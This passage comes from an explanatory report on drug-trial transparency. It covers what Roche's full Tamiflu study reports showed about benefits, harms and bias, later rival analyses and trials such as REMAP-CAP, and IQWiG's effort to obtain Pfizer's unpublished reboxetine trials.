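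A blank form contains no patient information, so releasing it poses no privacy risk. It was one of the most informative documents in the collection. Individual participant data without the form would have been less useful for this purpose, because a spreadsheet entry of "pneumonia" does not show what staff required before recording it.

### Prevention and transmission

Tamiflu did well in the prevention trials, in which people took it before they had symptoms. It reduced symptomatic influenza by 55%, or 3.05 percentage points (1.83 to 3.88), which implies a drop from about 5.5% to 2.5%. One person avoided the illness for every 33 who took the drug (26 to 55). In one trial among households where somebody was already ill, the difference was 13.6 points (9.52 to 15.47), or one person for every 7 who took it (6 to 11). People in these households were more likely to catch influenza, so there were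 more cases to prevent, and the larger difference doesn't necessarily mean the drug was more effective there.

The antibody problem also affects these results, because the trials identified influenza cases partly through laboratory tests. If Tamiflu suppresses antibodies, the trials would have missed some cases among people who took it. But antibody responses fell by about 8% in the treatment trials, far too little to account for a 55% reduction. The lack of full data on influenza-like illness from other causes is more serious, because without it the reviewers could not establish whether people who took the drug had fewer influenza-like illnesses overall.

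The trials did not show that Tamiflu prevents asymptomatic infection. The risk ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.39 to 3.33, which is too wide to be of much use. WHO's pandemic plan relied on the drug to interrupt transmission, which is different from preventing symptoms in the person who takes it. An infected person who feels well may still pass the virus on, and may be more likely to go to work.

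A direct test of transmission would randomise people with influenza to the drug or a placebo, leave the rest of their households untreated, and count how many of the untreated members become infected. The reviewers found no data in any document supporting the claim about transmission. They attributed the limited evidence on transmission and complications to the rarity of these events and to problems with the trials' design.

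### Which of the harms are well supported

The following table gives the main differences in side effects between Tamiflu and placebo reported in the Cochrane and *BMJ* papers. "Treatment" means trials in people who were already ill, and "prevention" means trials in people who were not.

| Event | Trials | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | One more or one fewer person affected per |
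|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | Adult treatment | 3.66 more (0.90 to 7.39) | 28 |
| Vomiting | Adult treatment | 4.56 more (2.39 to 7.58) | 22 |
| Vomiting | Child treatment | 5.34 more (1.75 to 10.29) | 19 |
| Nausea | Prevention | 4.15 more (0.86 to 9.51) | 25 |
| Headache | Prevention | 3.15 more (0.88 to 5.78) | 32 |
| Psychiatric events | Prevention | 1.06 more (0.07 to 2.76) | 94 |
| Kidney problems | Prevention | 0.67 more (0.01 fewer to 2.93 more) | 150 |
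| Diarrhoea | Adult treatment | 2.33 fewer (0.14 to 3.81) | 43 |
| Cardiac events | Adult treatment | 0.68 fewer (0.04 to 1.00) | 148 |

The evidence that Tamiflu increases nausea and vomiting is strong. The increases were similar in adults and children and in people with and without influenza, and the confidence intervals were well above zero. For every 100 adults treated, between four and five more would vomit and one fewer would report pneumonia.

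The psychiatric finding may be more important but is much less certain. The number needed to harm is 94, but its confidence interval runs from 36 to 1,538, so the risk could be substantial or negligible. The increase in psychiatric events appears in the combined figures for the periods during and after treatment. The reviewers also reported a dose-response effect in two treatment trials, WV15670 and WV15671, where psychiatric events became more common as the dose increased from placebo to 75 mg and then 150 mg twice a day (P = 0.038). They added this test after writing their protocol, which makes a P value close to 0.05 less persuasive, because they might have tested other ideas if the data had suggested them.

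The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The Cochrane review lists 82 analyses of Tamiflu against placebo as a treatment, not counting those for prevention. Even if the drug had no effect on anything, about four of the 82 would on average fall below P = 0.05 by chance. In the last two rows of the table, the evidence that Tamiflu prevents cardiac events is about as strong statistically as the evidence that it causes psychiatric ones, so a reader who accepts only the harmful result needs some other reason for doing so. One possible reason is that the drug may depress the central nervous system, a hypothesis that a member of the team had published in 2008.

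The finding on kidney problems is weaker still because its confidence interval includes zero. The 2014 papers nevertheless listed kidney problems among the drug's adverse effects. Heneghan and colleagues left them out of the abstract and plain-English summary of their 2016 report but kept the headaches and psychiatric events.

Some of the reviewers had taken part in legal disputes over the drug. According to the 2016 report, Rokuro Hama had provided expert opinions in 11 cases of suspected adverse reactions to Tamiflu. Jefferson became a scientific adviser to a legal team in a matter concerning the drug in 2014. He had also been a consultant for Roche in the late 1990s. These connections don't show that the calculations are wrong, but deciding which events count as psychiatric takes judgement, so it would be useful for people without such connections to repeat the coding.

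The underlying records were also ambiguous. Vomiting can be a symptom of influenza, a complication of it or a side effect of Tamiflu. The reviewers called such events "compliharms". The reports classified them as complications or harms by unclear rules, which seemed to depend partly on when the event occurred and whether the patient had tested positive for influenza. Reclassifying an event could make the drug look safer or less effective without any change to the patient's form.

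### Placebos, capsules and late amendments

The appendices to the full reports include certificates of analysis, in which the manufacturer describes the capsules' contents and appearance. These showed that some placebo capsules had caps of a different colour from those on the Tamiflu capsules. The reviewers judged that this difference left the blinding inadequately protected in 11 studies. A patient normally sees only one kind of capsule, so the colour alone would not reveal which treatment it was. The risk of unblinding is greater when staff handle both kinds, or when relatives in the same trial open their packets together. Unblinding matters most for outcomes that depend on a patient's report or an investigator's opinion, which in these trials included pneumonia.

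Unlike the Tamiflu capsules, the placebo capsules also contained dehydrocholic acid, a bile acid with some laxative effect. The reviewers could not tell whether the amount was enough to matter. If it was, it would have caused stomach and bowel complaints in the placebo group and hidden some of Tamiflu's harm. It might also explain why people on Tamiflu unexpectedly had less diarrhoea than those on placebo.

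The team also found problems in the dates. For each trial, it assembled a timeline of when patients enrolled, when Roche learned who had taken which capsule, and when Roche wrote or changed the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. Roche had amended some protocols late, and some analysis plans were missing. Without the original plan, an outsider cannot tell whether a change was made for practical reasons or because the results were disappointing. A late amendment can have an innocent cause. For example, too little influenza circulated in some seasons, and Roche gave this as its reason for pooling several trials in a single report.

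### How the ratings changed with more documents

The team also examined whether fuller documents changed how much they trusted the trials. Cochrane reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear under several headings, such as how the trial assigned patients to groups, whether blinding held, how many patients had missing data, and whether the report left out outcomes. *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) compared two sets of ratings for the same 14 trials. The 2012 ratings used the core reports, which contain the main text and tables. The later ratings used the full reports, which add protocols, analysis plans, randomisation lists and other appendices.

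| Rating from the core report | Number | Became "high" with the full report | Became or stayed "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 34 (55%) | 28 |
| Unclear | 42 | 28 (67%) | 14 |

Every rating of "high" stayed high. The reviewers had hoped to include journal articles as a third level, but too few trials had primary articles with usable ratings, and those ratings came from an older version of the tool. The study therefore cannot show how much a reader gains by moving from an article to a core report.

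The shift towards "high" is partly due to the team's decision not to allow "unclear" ratings for full reports. They reasoned that a document with no page limit should include all necessary details, so they counted missing information as a high risk. At a referee's suggestion, they also worked out that without this rule they would have rated 64 items as unclear, 34 of them because of doubts about missing data or about how the trial had classified complications and harms. Much of the movement from "low" to "high" therefore reflects uncertainty that the full reports revealed but did not resolve, and in some of these cases the reviewers had no proof that the trial was biased.

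The raters had also changed. An outside reviewer made the 2012 assessments, whereas one member of the team made the later ones, a second checked them, and the group then discussed them. By then the team had been arguing with Roche for four years. They acknowledge that some judgements were subjective and that they had little experience with documents of this size. Still, the comparison gives good reason to doubt a low rating based on a summary. Readers will usually accept a core report's statement that a trial was double-blind unless they see the appendices, where a certificate can describe capsules of two colours.

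### In what sense the reviewers overturned the claims

The four meanings of "overturned" set out earlier apply to different claims about Tamiflu, and two of the claims survived.

| Claim | Result of the full reports |
|---|---|
| It shortens the illness | Upheld, at about 17 hours in adults |
| It prevents symptoms in people who take it in advance | Upheld |
| It reduces hospital admissions | Not supported, though not disproved |
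| It prevents pneumonia | Not properly tested |
| It stops people from infecting others | Not properly tested |
| Its side effects are mainly nausea and vomiting | Possible new harms, with psychiatric events the most important |

None of the benefits turned into a harm when all the trials were included. The effect on hospital admission came closest to disappearing, with an estimate near 1, but the interval from 0.57 to 1.50 is too wide to show that there is no effect.

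Pneumonia is the hardest to classify. The pooled estimate favours Tamiflu and is statistically significant, so the trials contain some evidence of a benefit. But they didn't measure pneumonia reliably, and re-analysis can't supply X-ray results that were never reported. Settling the question would require a new trial with a fixed definition of pneumonia. The trial would have to be large, because only about 2% of adults on placebo reported pneumonia. It would need roughly 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 2.2% to 1.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

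## Why others read the same Tamiflu trials differently

In 2015, a year after the Cochrane review, Dobson and three colleagues published a rival analysis of the Tamiflu trials in the *Lancet*. Roche funded it with an unrestricted grant through a group called MUGAS. The analysis used individual participant data from published and unpublished trials in adults. Like the Cochrane review, it found that the drug shortens symptoms, but it also reported fewer hospital admissions and respiratory complications.

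*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, by the Melbourne influenza researchers Hurt and Kelly (2016), sets out the main figures. Among people with laboratory-confirmed influenza, Tamiflu shortened the illness from about five days to four. Of 1,591 infected people who took the drug, 9 (0.6%) went to hospital, compared with 22 of 1,302 (1.7%) on placebo, a reduction in risk that Dobson's team put at 63% (95% confidence interval 19 to 83%). Doctors prescribed antibiotics for a lower respiratory illness to 65 of 1,544 people on Tamiflu (4.2%) and 110 of 1,263 on placebo (8.7%), a reduction of 44% (25 to 58%).

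Hurt and Kelly thought critics had overstated the importance of Roche's funding, because the grant was at arm's length and the main result matched Cochrane's. They were less convinced by the figures for hospital admissions and antibiotic use, which were secondary outcomes.

### Everyone randomised or only the infected

Jefferson's Cochrane team had analysed everyone randomised, partly because Tamiflu seems to weaken the antibody response that some trials used to identify infection. Dobson's team analysed both this full group and the infected patients alone. They found that the drug shortened illness in infected people but not in those whose symptoms had another cause. They concluded that it acts on the influenza virus, whereas Jefferson's team had suggested a less specific effect.

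A later, publicly funded trial provides evidence to the contrary. It compared Tamiflu with usual care in 3,266 patients in European general practice. Those who received the drug recovered about a day sooner, whether or not they tested positive for influenza. But nobody took a placebo, so the patients' expectations could explain some of the difference.

The choice of population matters more for hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 randomised trials with 6,166 infected people aged 12 and over. Nine were Roche trials, and for eight of those the team used previously unpublished study reports that the Cochrane reviewers had made public. They found the hospitalised patients in the narratives of serious adverse events, then used each patient's identification number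 to look up the laboratory result, which only the company and the regulators could have done in 2009.

| Analysis | Who counted | Risk ratio for admission (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson and colleagues, 2014 | Everyone randomised | 0.92 (0.57 to 1.50) |
| Dobson, 2015 | Infected only | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.81) |
| Hanula and colleagues, industry-sponsored trials | Infected only | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.97) |
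| Hanula and colleagues, Roche trials | Everyone randomised | 0.68 (0.40 to 1.14) |
| Hanula and colleagues, all 15 trials | Infected only | 0.79 (0.48 to 1.29) |

Within the Roche trials, the apparent benefit is statistically significant among the infected and not among everyone randomised. This could simply be dilution. About two-thirds of the participants in those trials counted as infected. Suppose Tamiflu halves admissions among them, does nothing for the other third, and both groups are equally likely to need hospital without it. The expected ratio for everyone is then:

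(2/3 × 0.50) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.67

Hanula and colleagues obtained 0.68, so a real benefit confined to infected people would fit their figures well. But bias in deciding who was infected could produce much the same pattern, and readers cannot tell from the pooled figures which explanation is right.

The 2014 review's ratio was 0.92, while Hanula's was 0.68. Part of the reason may be that Hanula and colleagues counted only each patient's first admission and left out people on more than the approved dose, while the earlier review included readmissions. With so few admissions, choices like these can change the result noticeably. Dilution does not explain the difference, since both counted everyone randomised.

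The benefit also shrank as independent trials joined the analysis. Hanula and colleagues offer several explanations. Roche's trials mostly confirmed infection by growing the virus in culture, and the newer PCR tests, which detect its genetic material, may also pick up milder cases. The antibody problem could have made the older results look better than they should have. Resistance to the drug has also risen, from 0.32% of viruses in the early 2000s to 3.56% between 2008 and 2013, but that is too low to explain much. If Tamiflu halved admissions and failed completely in 3.56% of patients, the ratio would rise only from 0.50 to about 0.52.

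### Which complications to count

Dobson's team avoided the unverified diagnoses of pneumonia by counting only lower respiratory complications that led to an antibiotic prescription. This is a reasonable choice because staff can record a prescription more reliably than a suspected pneumonia, and fewer prescriptions would be a benefit in themselves. On the raw figures, doctors would have to treat about 22 infected people with Tamiflu to avoid one prescription. In the 2014 review, treating the same number of adults caused one more case of vomiting.

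But a prescription still depends on a doctor's opinion, and Hurt and Kelly point out that the trials had no formal criteria for diagnosing a lower respiratory infection. The outcome therefore shares some of the weakness of the pneumonia reports. A drug that only relieves a cough sooner could reduce prescriptions without preventing any infections.

The two sides came to describe the evidence on pneumonia in similar terms. *Impact of neuraminidase inhibitors on influenza A(H1N1)pdm09‐related pneumonia* repeats the Cochrane team's description of the trial diagnoses as self-reported and unverified. It is an observational study of hospital patients by a group whose earlier work Roche had funded.

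### Outcomes too rare for the trials

When the 2014 review appeared, the Science Media Centre published *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza*, an assessment by volunteer statisticians. It broadly supported the review's conclusions but warned that even the pooled trials had too few complications to rule out a benefit. It also objected that the review called the benefit for symptoms small, which is a value judgement, but did not describe the increases in side effects as small, although some arguably were.

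The same rarity limits Dobson's result on admissions, which rests on just 31 people admitted to hospital. If Tamiflu had no effect, about 17 of them would be expected in the larger drug group and 14 in the placebo group. The actual split was 9 to 22, which would be unusual by chance alone. By a simple calculation from the raw figures, though, five more admissions among infected people on Tamiflu would have made the confidence interval include no effect.

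The antibody problem probably could not have hidden five admissions by itself. If the analysis wrongly excluded 5% of the roughly 2,400 people on the drug, or 120 people, about two of them would have gone to hospital at the placebo group's admission rate. The number could be higher if patients who became seriously ill were less likely to show an antibody rise. Dobson's finding is therefore better evidence than its critics sometimes allow, but it is based on few events in a secondary analysis, and the later independent trials did not confirm it.

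The Science Media Centre's statisticians considered the evidence for the psychiatric harms reported in 2014 weak. In trials of standard-dose treatment, Hanula and colleagues found psychiatric events in 12 of 2,247 people on Tamiflu and 16 of 1,758 on placebo, a risk ratio of 0.67 (0.29 to 1.53). This result does not support the 2014 warning, but the interval is wide, and people in prevention trials take the drug for longer.

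Hanula and colleagues confirmed the increases in nausea and vomiting. Their article gives numbers needed to harm of about 9 and 6, which cannot be right given its own counts. Nausea affected 9.6% of people on Tamiflu and 6.8% on placebo, or about one extra case for every 36 people treated. The figure for vomiting is about one in 27.

The CDC's *Influenza Antiviral Medications* mentions sporadic, transient neuropsychiatric events after Tamiflu went on sale, mostly self-injury or delirium in Japanese children. These reports add little certainty because influenza can itself affect the brain. A report of delirium in a child with influenza who took Tamiflu does not show whether the drug or the illness was responsible.

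### What hospital records add

The licensing trials mostly enrolled people who were well enough to stay at home, so researchers looked for evidence on deaths in the records of hospital patients, especially from the 2009 pandemic. In the largest such analysis, which Roche funded, Muthuri and colleagues (2014) combined individual data on more than 29,000 patients from 78 studies. According to Hurt and Kelly, adults who started treatment within 48 hours of falling ill had half the odds of death of untreated adults (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.67).

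Hurt and Kelly give a plausible reason why a drug that shortens a mild illness by less than a day could halve the odds of dying from a severe one. In otherwise healthy people, the amount of virus may already have peaked when they begin treatment, so the drug may have little effect. Severely ill patients carry more virus for longer, so they might benefit more.

The records have a serious weakness, however, because nobody randomised these patients. Doctors may have treated the sicker ones first or given up on those who were dying. Timing creates another bias, because a patient has to survive long enough to receive the drug. Suppose that 20 of 200 patients die on the first day, before treatment. Doctors then give a useless drug to half of the remaining 180, and 9 of the 90 people in each half die. A careless analyst would count 9 deaths among 90 treated patients (10%) and 29 among 110 untreated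 ones (26%), and conclude that the drug cut the risk of death by more than 60%.

Muthuri and colleagues adjusted for the timing of treatment, for other illnesses and for how likely each patient was to receive the drug. Critics disputed whether this was enough. In the mortality part of their 2016 report, Heneghan and colleagues did not find fewer deaths among treated patients once they allowed for when treatment began.

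Some of the other observational results seem implausibly good. Hurt and Kelly cite a review of American records, apparently sponsored by Roche, in which 1 of 39,202 treated patients died, compared with 56 of 136,799 untreated ones. Untreated patients were thus 16 times as likely to die. It is much easier to believe that the treated patients were healthier or had better access to care than that Tamiflu made so large a difference.

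More recent studies have found smaller differences. *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* (Bai, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,073 hospital patients. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower among those who received Tamiflu within two days of admission. *Largest Real-World Study Finds Early Flu Antiviral Treatment Reduces ICU Admissions* (Milzer, 2026) describes a study of children in hospital in which early treatment was associated with a 31% lower likelihood of intensive care. These studies matter because they concern the patients the licensing trials left out. But having more records does not remove bias in who receives the drug, and Bai and colleagues themselves called for trials.

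### Trials in hospital patients

In 2016 Hurt and Kelly thought a placebo trial in severe influenza would be unethical, because Tamiflu was already the standard treatment. Other researchers disagreed, because that standard lacked randomised evidence. *Antivirals for treatment of severe influenza*, a systematic review from 2024, found very uncertain evidence on whether Tamiflu reduces deaths in severe seasonal influenza. The direct evidence came from one trial of 74 patients.

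Two large trials have since compared Tamiflu with no antiviral in hospital patients. RECOVERY, run from Oxford, accepts patients with influenza of varying severity. REMAP-CAP focused on critically ill people, and its investigators posted results online on 27 July 2026. According to The SGEM (2026), a podcast and website on emergency medicine, REMAP-CAP's 442 patients all needed breathing support or drugs to support their circulation. Half had been ill for at least five days when they entered the trial.

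| Assigned treatment | Deaths within 90 days | Adjusted odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antiviral | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | Comparison group | |
| Tamiflu for 5 days | 32 of 162 (19.8%) | 2.13 (1.03 to 4.52) | 98.0% |
| Tamiflu for 10 days | 30 of 155 (19.4%) | 2.17 (1.05 to 4.64) | 98.2% |

A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. The investigators had set a threshold in advance for judging a treatment inferior, and they stopped both Tamiflu groups when the results crossed it. *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*, from UMC Utrecht, the trial's European sponsor, called the findings surprising.

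These results are surprising enough to need confirmation. Only 79 of the 139 hospitals allowed patients to go untreated, so the comparison group came from fewer places than the treated groups. Patients assigned to Tamiflu were also sicker at the start. Adjusting for that would normally reduce the apparent harm, but here the adjusted difference in deaths (9.7 percentage points) was larger than the raw one (5.8 points). Pooling both Tamiflu groups without adjustment gives an odds ratio of about 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.7. This shows how much the result depends on the model, although the raw comparison is not a better estimate because it ignores differences between hospitals.

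The SGEM lists further problems. Doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, and the investigators did not record what other medicines patients received afterwards. Nearly half of all patients had already taken one dose of Tamiflu. The plan for this analysis was finished after the decision to stop, though before the final analysis. When the investigators restricted the comparison to hospitals that offered every option, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller and very uncertain. The SGEM nevertheless advised against routine Tamiflu for patients this ill. REMAP-CAP notes that the paper has not yet been formally peer reviewed.

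Timing may explain why critically ill patients fare differently. ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu "Pre-Release"* (2026) suggests that by the time patients need organ support, much of the damage may come from inflammation and secondary infection, in which case an antiviral would come too late. Harm appeared more likely in patients who entered the trial at least five days after their symptoms began, but comparisons between such small subgroups are unreliable. Even if late treatment explains a lack of benefit, it may not explain extra deaths.

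RECOVERY has continued. In June 2026 its independent monitoring committee looked at REMAP-CAP's figures alongside RECOVERY's own unpublished data. The committee's chairman, Sandercock (2026), wrote in *RECOVERY trial DMC report* that they "saw no cogent reason" to change the trial. In March, Sandercock (2026) had counted 451 patients in RECOVERY's Tamiflu comparison. Critically ill patients can still enter the trial, and RECOVERY described a major, previously unrecognised harm as possible but very surprising. The committee's decision does not show that Tamiflu is safe, because such committees normally intervene only on strong evidence.

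### What doctors are told now

Official advice has changed little since the full reports came out. The CDC recommends Tamiflu as soon as possible for anyone in hospital with suspected or confirmed influenza, even if they fell ill more than 48 hours earlier. It acknowledges that this advice rests on observational studies and expert opinion. The WHO conditionally recommends the drug for severe influenza and emphasizes early treatment.

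*WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir* reports that WHO had earlier moved Tamiflu from the core to the complementary section of its essential medicines list and restricted it to critically ill hospital patients. REMAP-CAP later found higher mortality in much the same group.

In England, the January 2026 version of the UKHSA's *Guidance on use of antiviral agents* advised against antivirals for most previously healthy people with non-severe influenza. The agency recommended Tamiflu for people at higher risk and for severe illness. It cited Dobson's result, a reduction in admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%, as key evidence for treating people at risk.

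The agency updated its guidance on 23 October 2026. Members of the 2014 Cochrane review team, who had asked the UK's four chief medical officers to reconsider Tamiflu, criticise the new version in Trust the Evidence's *Leading you up the Garden Path*. They say the guidance acknowledges REMAP-CAP's results but keeps Tamiflu as the first choice even for critically ill patients, mainly because the trial's patients received it late. Trust the Evidence adds that the guidance cites Dobson and omits the Cochrane review. The deputy chief medical officer replied that government advisers had considered REMAP-CAP and that it was right to wait for RECOVERY. The reviewers want to see the advisers' assessment, which they say the guidance does not provide.

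Australian intensive care units received advice to pause Tamiflu for critically ill patients while the trial team completed its analysis, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*. The advice followed discussions with the country's chief medical officer. British and Australian officials were therefore giving different advice for the same patients based on the same trial. Either course is defensible, since the evidence of harm is uncertain and there is no good randomised evidence of benefit.

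### The lawsuit

Jefferson also sued Roche in an American court under the False Claims Act, which allows a private person to sue on the government's behalf over money obtained by deception and to keep part of any money recovered. His suit, filed in 2014, alleged that Roche had fraudulently induced the government to stockpile Tamiflu. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the case in *FCA Suit Alleging Manufacturer Fraudulently Induced HHS to Stockpile $1.4B of Tamiflu* (2020).

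On 28 September 2020, the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused Roche's request to dismiss the case, ruling that Jefferson had stated a plausible claim (*Jefferson v. Roche*, 2020). At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true. Jefferson moved to end the suit in July 2023, and Roche agreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023). The court therefore never ruled on whether Roche had misrepresented the drug's benefits.

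### The trials still needed

The released reports settled most of the argument over what happened in Roche's trials. Both sides now accept that Tamiflu shortens symptoms by between half a day and a day, that it causes nausea and vomiting, and that nobody properly verified the pneumonia diagnoses. Hanula and colleagues also used the reports to test how much the result for hospital admissions depended on who was counted as infected. Further analysis of the reports cannot show whether the drug prevents admissions, because the trials were too small.

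Hanula and colleagues calculated how many participants a trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in hospital admissions. It would need 30,716 if 1% of untreated patients are admitted, or 15,232 among people at higher risk, with an admission rate of 2%. These numbers are large but feasible. PANORAMIC, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, recruited 25,783 people in under five months. An influenza trial of that size could also settle whether Tamiflu prevents pneumonia, if X-rays were used to confirm the diagnosis.

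RECOVERY may show whether Tamiflu saves lives, has no effect or does harm in patients already in hospital, and whether starting early matters. RECOVERY's *Oseltamivir for influenza* (2024) says the trial is making this comparison because treatment guidelines rely on observational results, which may be inaccurate. The trial will not show whether treating one person protects the rest of the household, which would need a separate study.

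## Reboxetine: a German institute presses a company to release its trials

Reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer sells as Edronax, is a clearer case of publication bias than Tamiflu, whose full reports left several of the disputed benefits uncertain. The unpublished reboxetine trials were large, and adding them removed most of the drug's apparent advantage over placebo. The outsider this time was an official German body, the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which had asked the EMA for the inhaled insulin reports in 2007.

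### Why Germany assesses drugs that already have a licence

A licence allows a company to sell a drug but does not settle whether insurers should pay for it, or whether the drug works better than cheaper treatments for the same illness. In Germany, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), the main decision-making body of the statutory health insurance system, decides what the insurers cover and commissions IQWiG to assess the evidence. Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser, who all worked at IQWiG, describe it in *Finding studies on reboxetine* (2010) as an independent non-profit foundation, set up in 2004 and funded mainly by a levy on hospital and outpatient care.

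The committee had good reasons to ask about reboxetine. A day's treatment cost between €1.87 and €2.09, compared with €0.52 for the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most commonly prescribed antidepressants. Germany had also approved reboxetine back in December 1997, and nine of the 13 trials that IQWiG's researchers later analysed in the *BMJ* ended after that year.

Regulators have a legal right to the complete data on a drug. In 2009 no law obliged a company to give the same data to a body that assessed the drug after licensing, so IQWiG relied on voluntary agreements. It had settled the general terms with the German association of research-based drug companies in 2005. For each assessment, it asked the manufacturer to accept three conditions:

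- to supply a list of all the trials of the drug it had sponsored, published and unpublished
- to supply full documents, generally the clinical study reports, for every relevant trial that IQWiG selected from the list
- to let IQWiG publish any relevant data that had not appeared before

The list matters most, because a company that decides which trials to mention can bias an assessment even if every report it hands over is complete. The third condition lets readers check the result. Wieseler and colleagues note that other assessment bodies accept data in commercial confidence, but IQWiG does not. Cochrane's reviewers took the same position when they refused to sign Roche's confidentiality agreement.

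### From refusal to release

Pfizer gave IQWiG a list of published trials and the documents from its European licence application. Despite repeated requests, it did not supply a complete list of unpublished trials, and it gave no reason, according to IQWiG's *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009). GlaxoSmithKline, whose antidepressant bupropion XL was part of the same assessment, provided everything IQWiG asked for.

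IQWiG knew that trials were missing because earlier reviews of reboxetine had mentioned them. In its own search, it found at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, but it had usable data on only about 1,600 of those patients. Key information was missing for nine of the 16 trials.

In *Preliminary report on antidepressants published* (10 June 2009), IQWiG announced that it could not derive proof of reboxetine's benefit from the data it had. It had data on the 1,600 patients but not on almost two thirds of all reboxetine patients, and it judged that any estimate would probably mislead, so it made none. For a third antidepressant, mirtazapine, IQWiG had 27 of at least 31 trials, and it pooled the data and added a warning.

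Pfizer publicly replied that it had supplied sufficient data, namely those "that from our point of view are suited for a benefit assessment". IQWiG's conditions were meant to prevent this kind of selection. Soon afterwards, however, the company handed over most of the missing data. IQWiG attributed this to public pressure, but the prospect of losing reimbursement in Germany may also have played a part.

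The release added ten trials, seven of them unpublished and three published only in part. The final report, which IQWiG summarised in *Antidepressants* (2009) on 24 November, covered 17 trials with about 5,100 patients. IQWiG found no proof that reboxetine helped, either in treating depression or in preventing relapse. It found only indications of a benefit, in two trials. Patients in a very small hospital trial responded better than those on placebo, and one outpatient trial suggested that the drug prevented relapse. IQWiG did find proof of harm, because patients on reboxetine stopped treatment over side effects more often than those on placebo or on the SSRI fluoxetine.

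On the same day, IQWiG published Pfizer's list of 24 numbered trials and a conference poster. The record was still incomplete. IQWiG never received a full report of a trial comparing reboxetine with the antidepressant venlafaxine, and for one important trial, number 014, it had only an addendum to the study report.

### Thirteen trials and 4,098 patients

Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues published the main results in the *BMJ* in October 2010 as *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*. They excluded the two relapse trials and two trials against older antidepressants, leaving 13 trials with 4,098 patients. These trials compared reboxetine with a placebo, an SSRI or both for at least six weeks. Data from 3,033 of the patients (74%) had not been adequately published. All but one of the trials came from companies that later became part of Pfizer, so the failure to publish began before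 Pfizer owned the drug.

The trials measured depression on the Hamilton scale, a clinician-completed questionnaire on which a higher score means more severe illness. A patient "responded" if the score fell by at least half. "Remission" meant a score of 10 or below (8 or below in one trial).

| Comparison | Outcome | Reboxetine | Comparison group | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
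| Placebo | Remission | 455 of 1,064 (43%) | 413 of 1,058 (39%) | 1.17 (0.91 to 1.51) |
| Placebo | Response | 539 of 1,064 (51%) | 482 of 1,058 (46%) | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.56) |
| Placebo | Any adverse event | 947 of 1,133 (84%) | 804 of 1,115 (72%) | 2.14 (1.59 to 2.88) |
| Placebo | Stopped because of adverse events | 137 of 1,133 (12%) | 64 of 1,115 (6%) | 2.21 (1.45 to 3.37) |
| SSRIs | Remission | 495 of 1,071 (46%) | 564 of 1,093 (52%) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.96) |
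| SSRIs | Response | 582 of 1,071 (54%) | 655 of 1,093 (60%) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.95) |
| SSRIs | Any adverse event | 891 of 1,077 (83%) | 897 of 1,096 (82%) | 1.06 (0.82 to 1.36) |
| Fluoxetine | Stopped because of adverse events | 55 of 398 (14%) | 32 of 408 (8%) | 1.79 (1.06 to 3.05) |

Reboxetine had no statistically significant advantage over placebo and did worse than the SSRIs on both measures of benefit. For every 16 people who took it instead of a placebo, one more stopped because of side effects. Serious adverse events were rare and did not differ significantly between the groups. Six of the 18 events related to suicide occurred on reboxetine, and the only death was in a placebo group. The trials lasted six or eight weeks and were far too short and small to establish anything about suicide.

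Antidepressant trials sometimes fail to show a benefit even for a drug that works, for example because many patients on placebo also recover. Four of the trials test this explanation because each compared reboxetine, an SSRI and a placebo. Eyding and colleagues found that the SSRIs beat placebo in these trials, so the trials could detect an effective antidepressant, but reboxetine did not beat placebo. Pooling the patients gives remission rates of 51% on SSRIs, 46% on reboxetine and 41% on placebo. About three quarters of reboxetine's lead over placebo comes from trial 014. In the other three trials, the rates were 52% on SSRIs, 46% on reboxetine and 44% on placebo.

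The comparison with SSRIs may even have favored reboxetine, because in five trials patients on fluoxetine or citalopram took a smaller fraction of the maximum approved dose than patients on reboxetine. Eyding and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since higher doses of the two SSRIs do not clearly work better.

### How one published trial changed the estimate

Trial 014 was the only placebo-controlled trial with published results on remission. After eight weeks, 60 of 126 patients on reboxetine were in remission, against 34 of 128 on placebo. The odds ratio is:

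(60/66) ÷ (34/94) = 2.51

A doctor who read only the published literature would see remission rates of 48% and 27%, and would expect one extra remission for every five patients treated. The other six trials had 1,868 patients, and their remission rates were 42% and 41%. When all seven trials are added together, the odds ratio is:

(455/609) ÷ (413/645) = 1.17

Eyding and colleagues weighted the trials statistically instead of simply adding up the patients, but reached the same figure. They defined publication bias as the percentage by which the published odds ratio exceeded the overall one:

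100 × (2.51/1.17 − 1) = 114.5

This is the 115% in the paper's own table, which gives the following results.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, published trials | Odds ratio, all trials | Published compared with all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission, against placebo | 2.51 | 1.17 | 115% higher |
| Response, against placebo | 2.47 | 1.24 | 99% higher |
| Remission, against SSRIs | 0.98 | 0.80 | 23% higher |
| Response, against SSRIs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 19% higher |
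| Any adverse event, against placebo | 2.67 | 2.14 | 25% higher |
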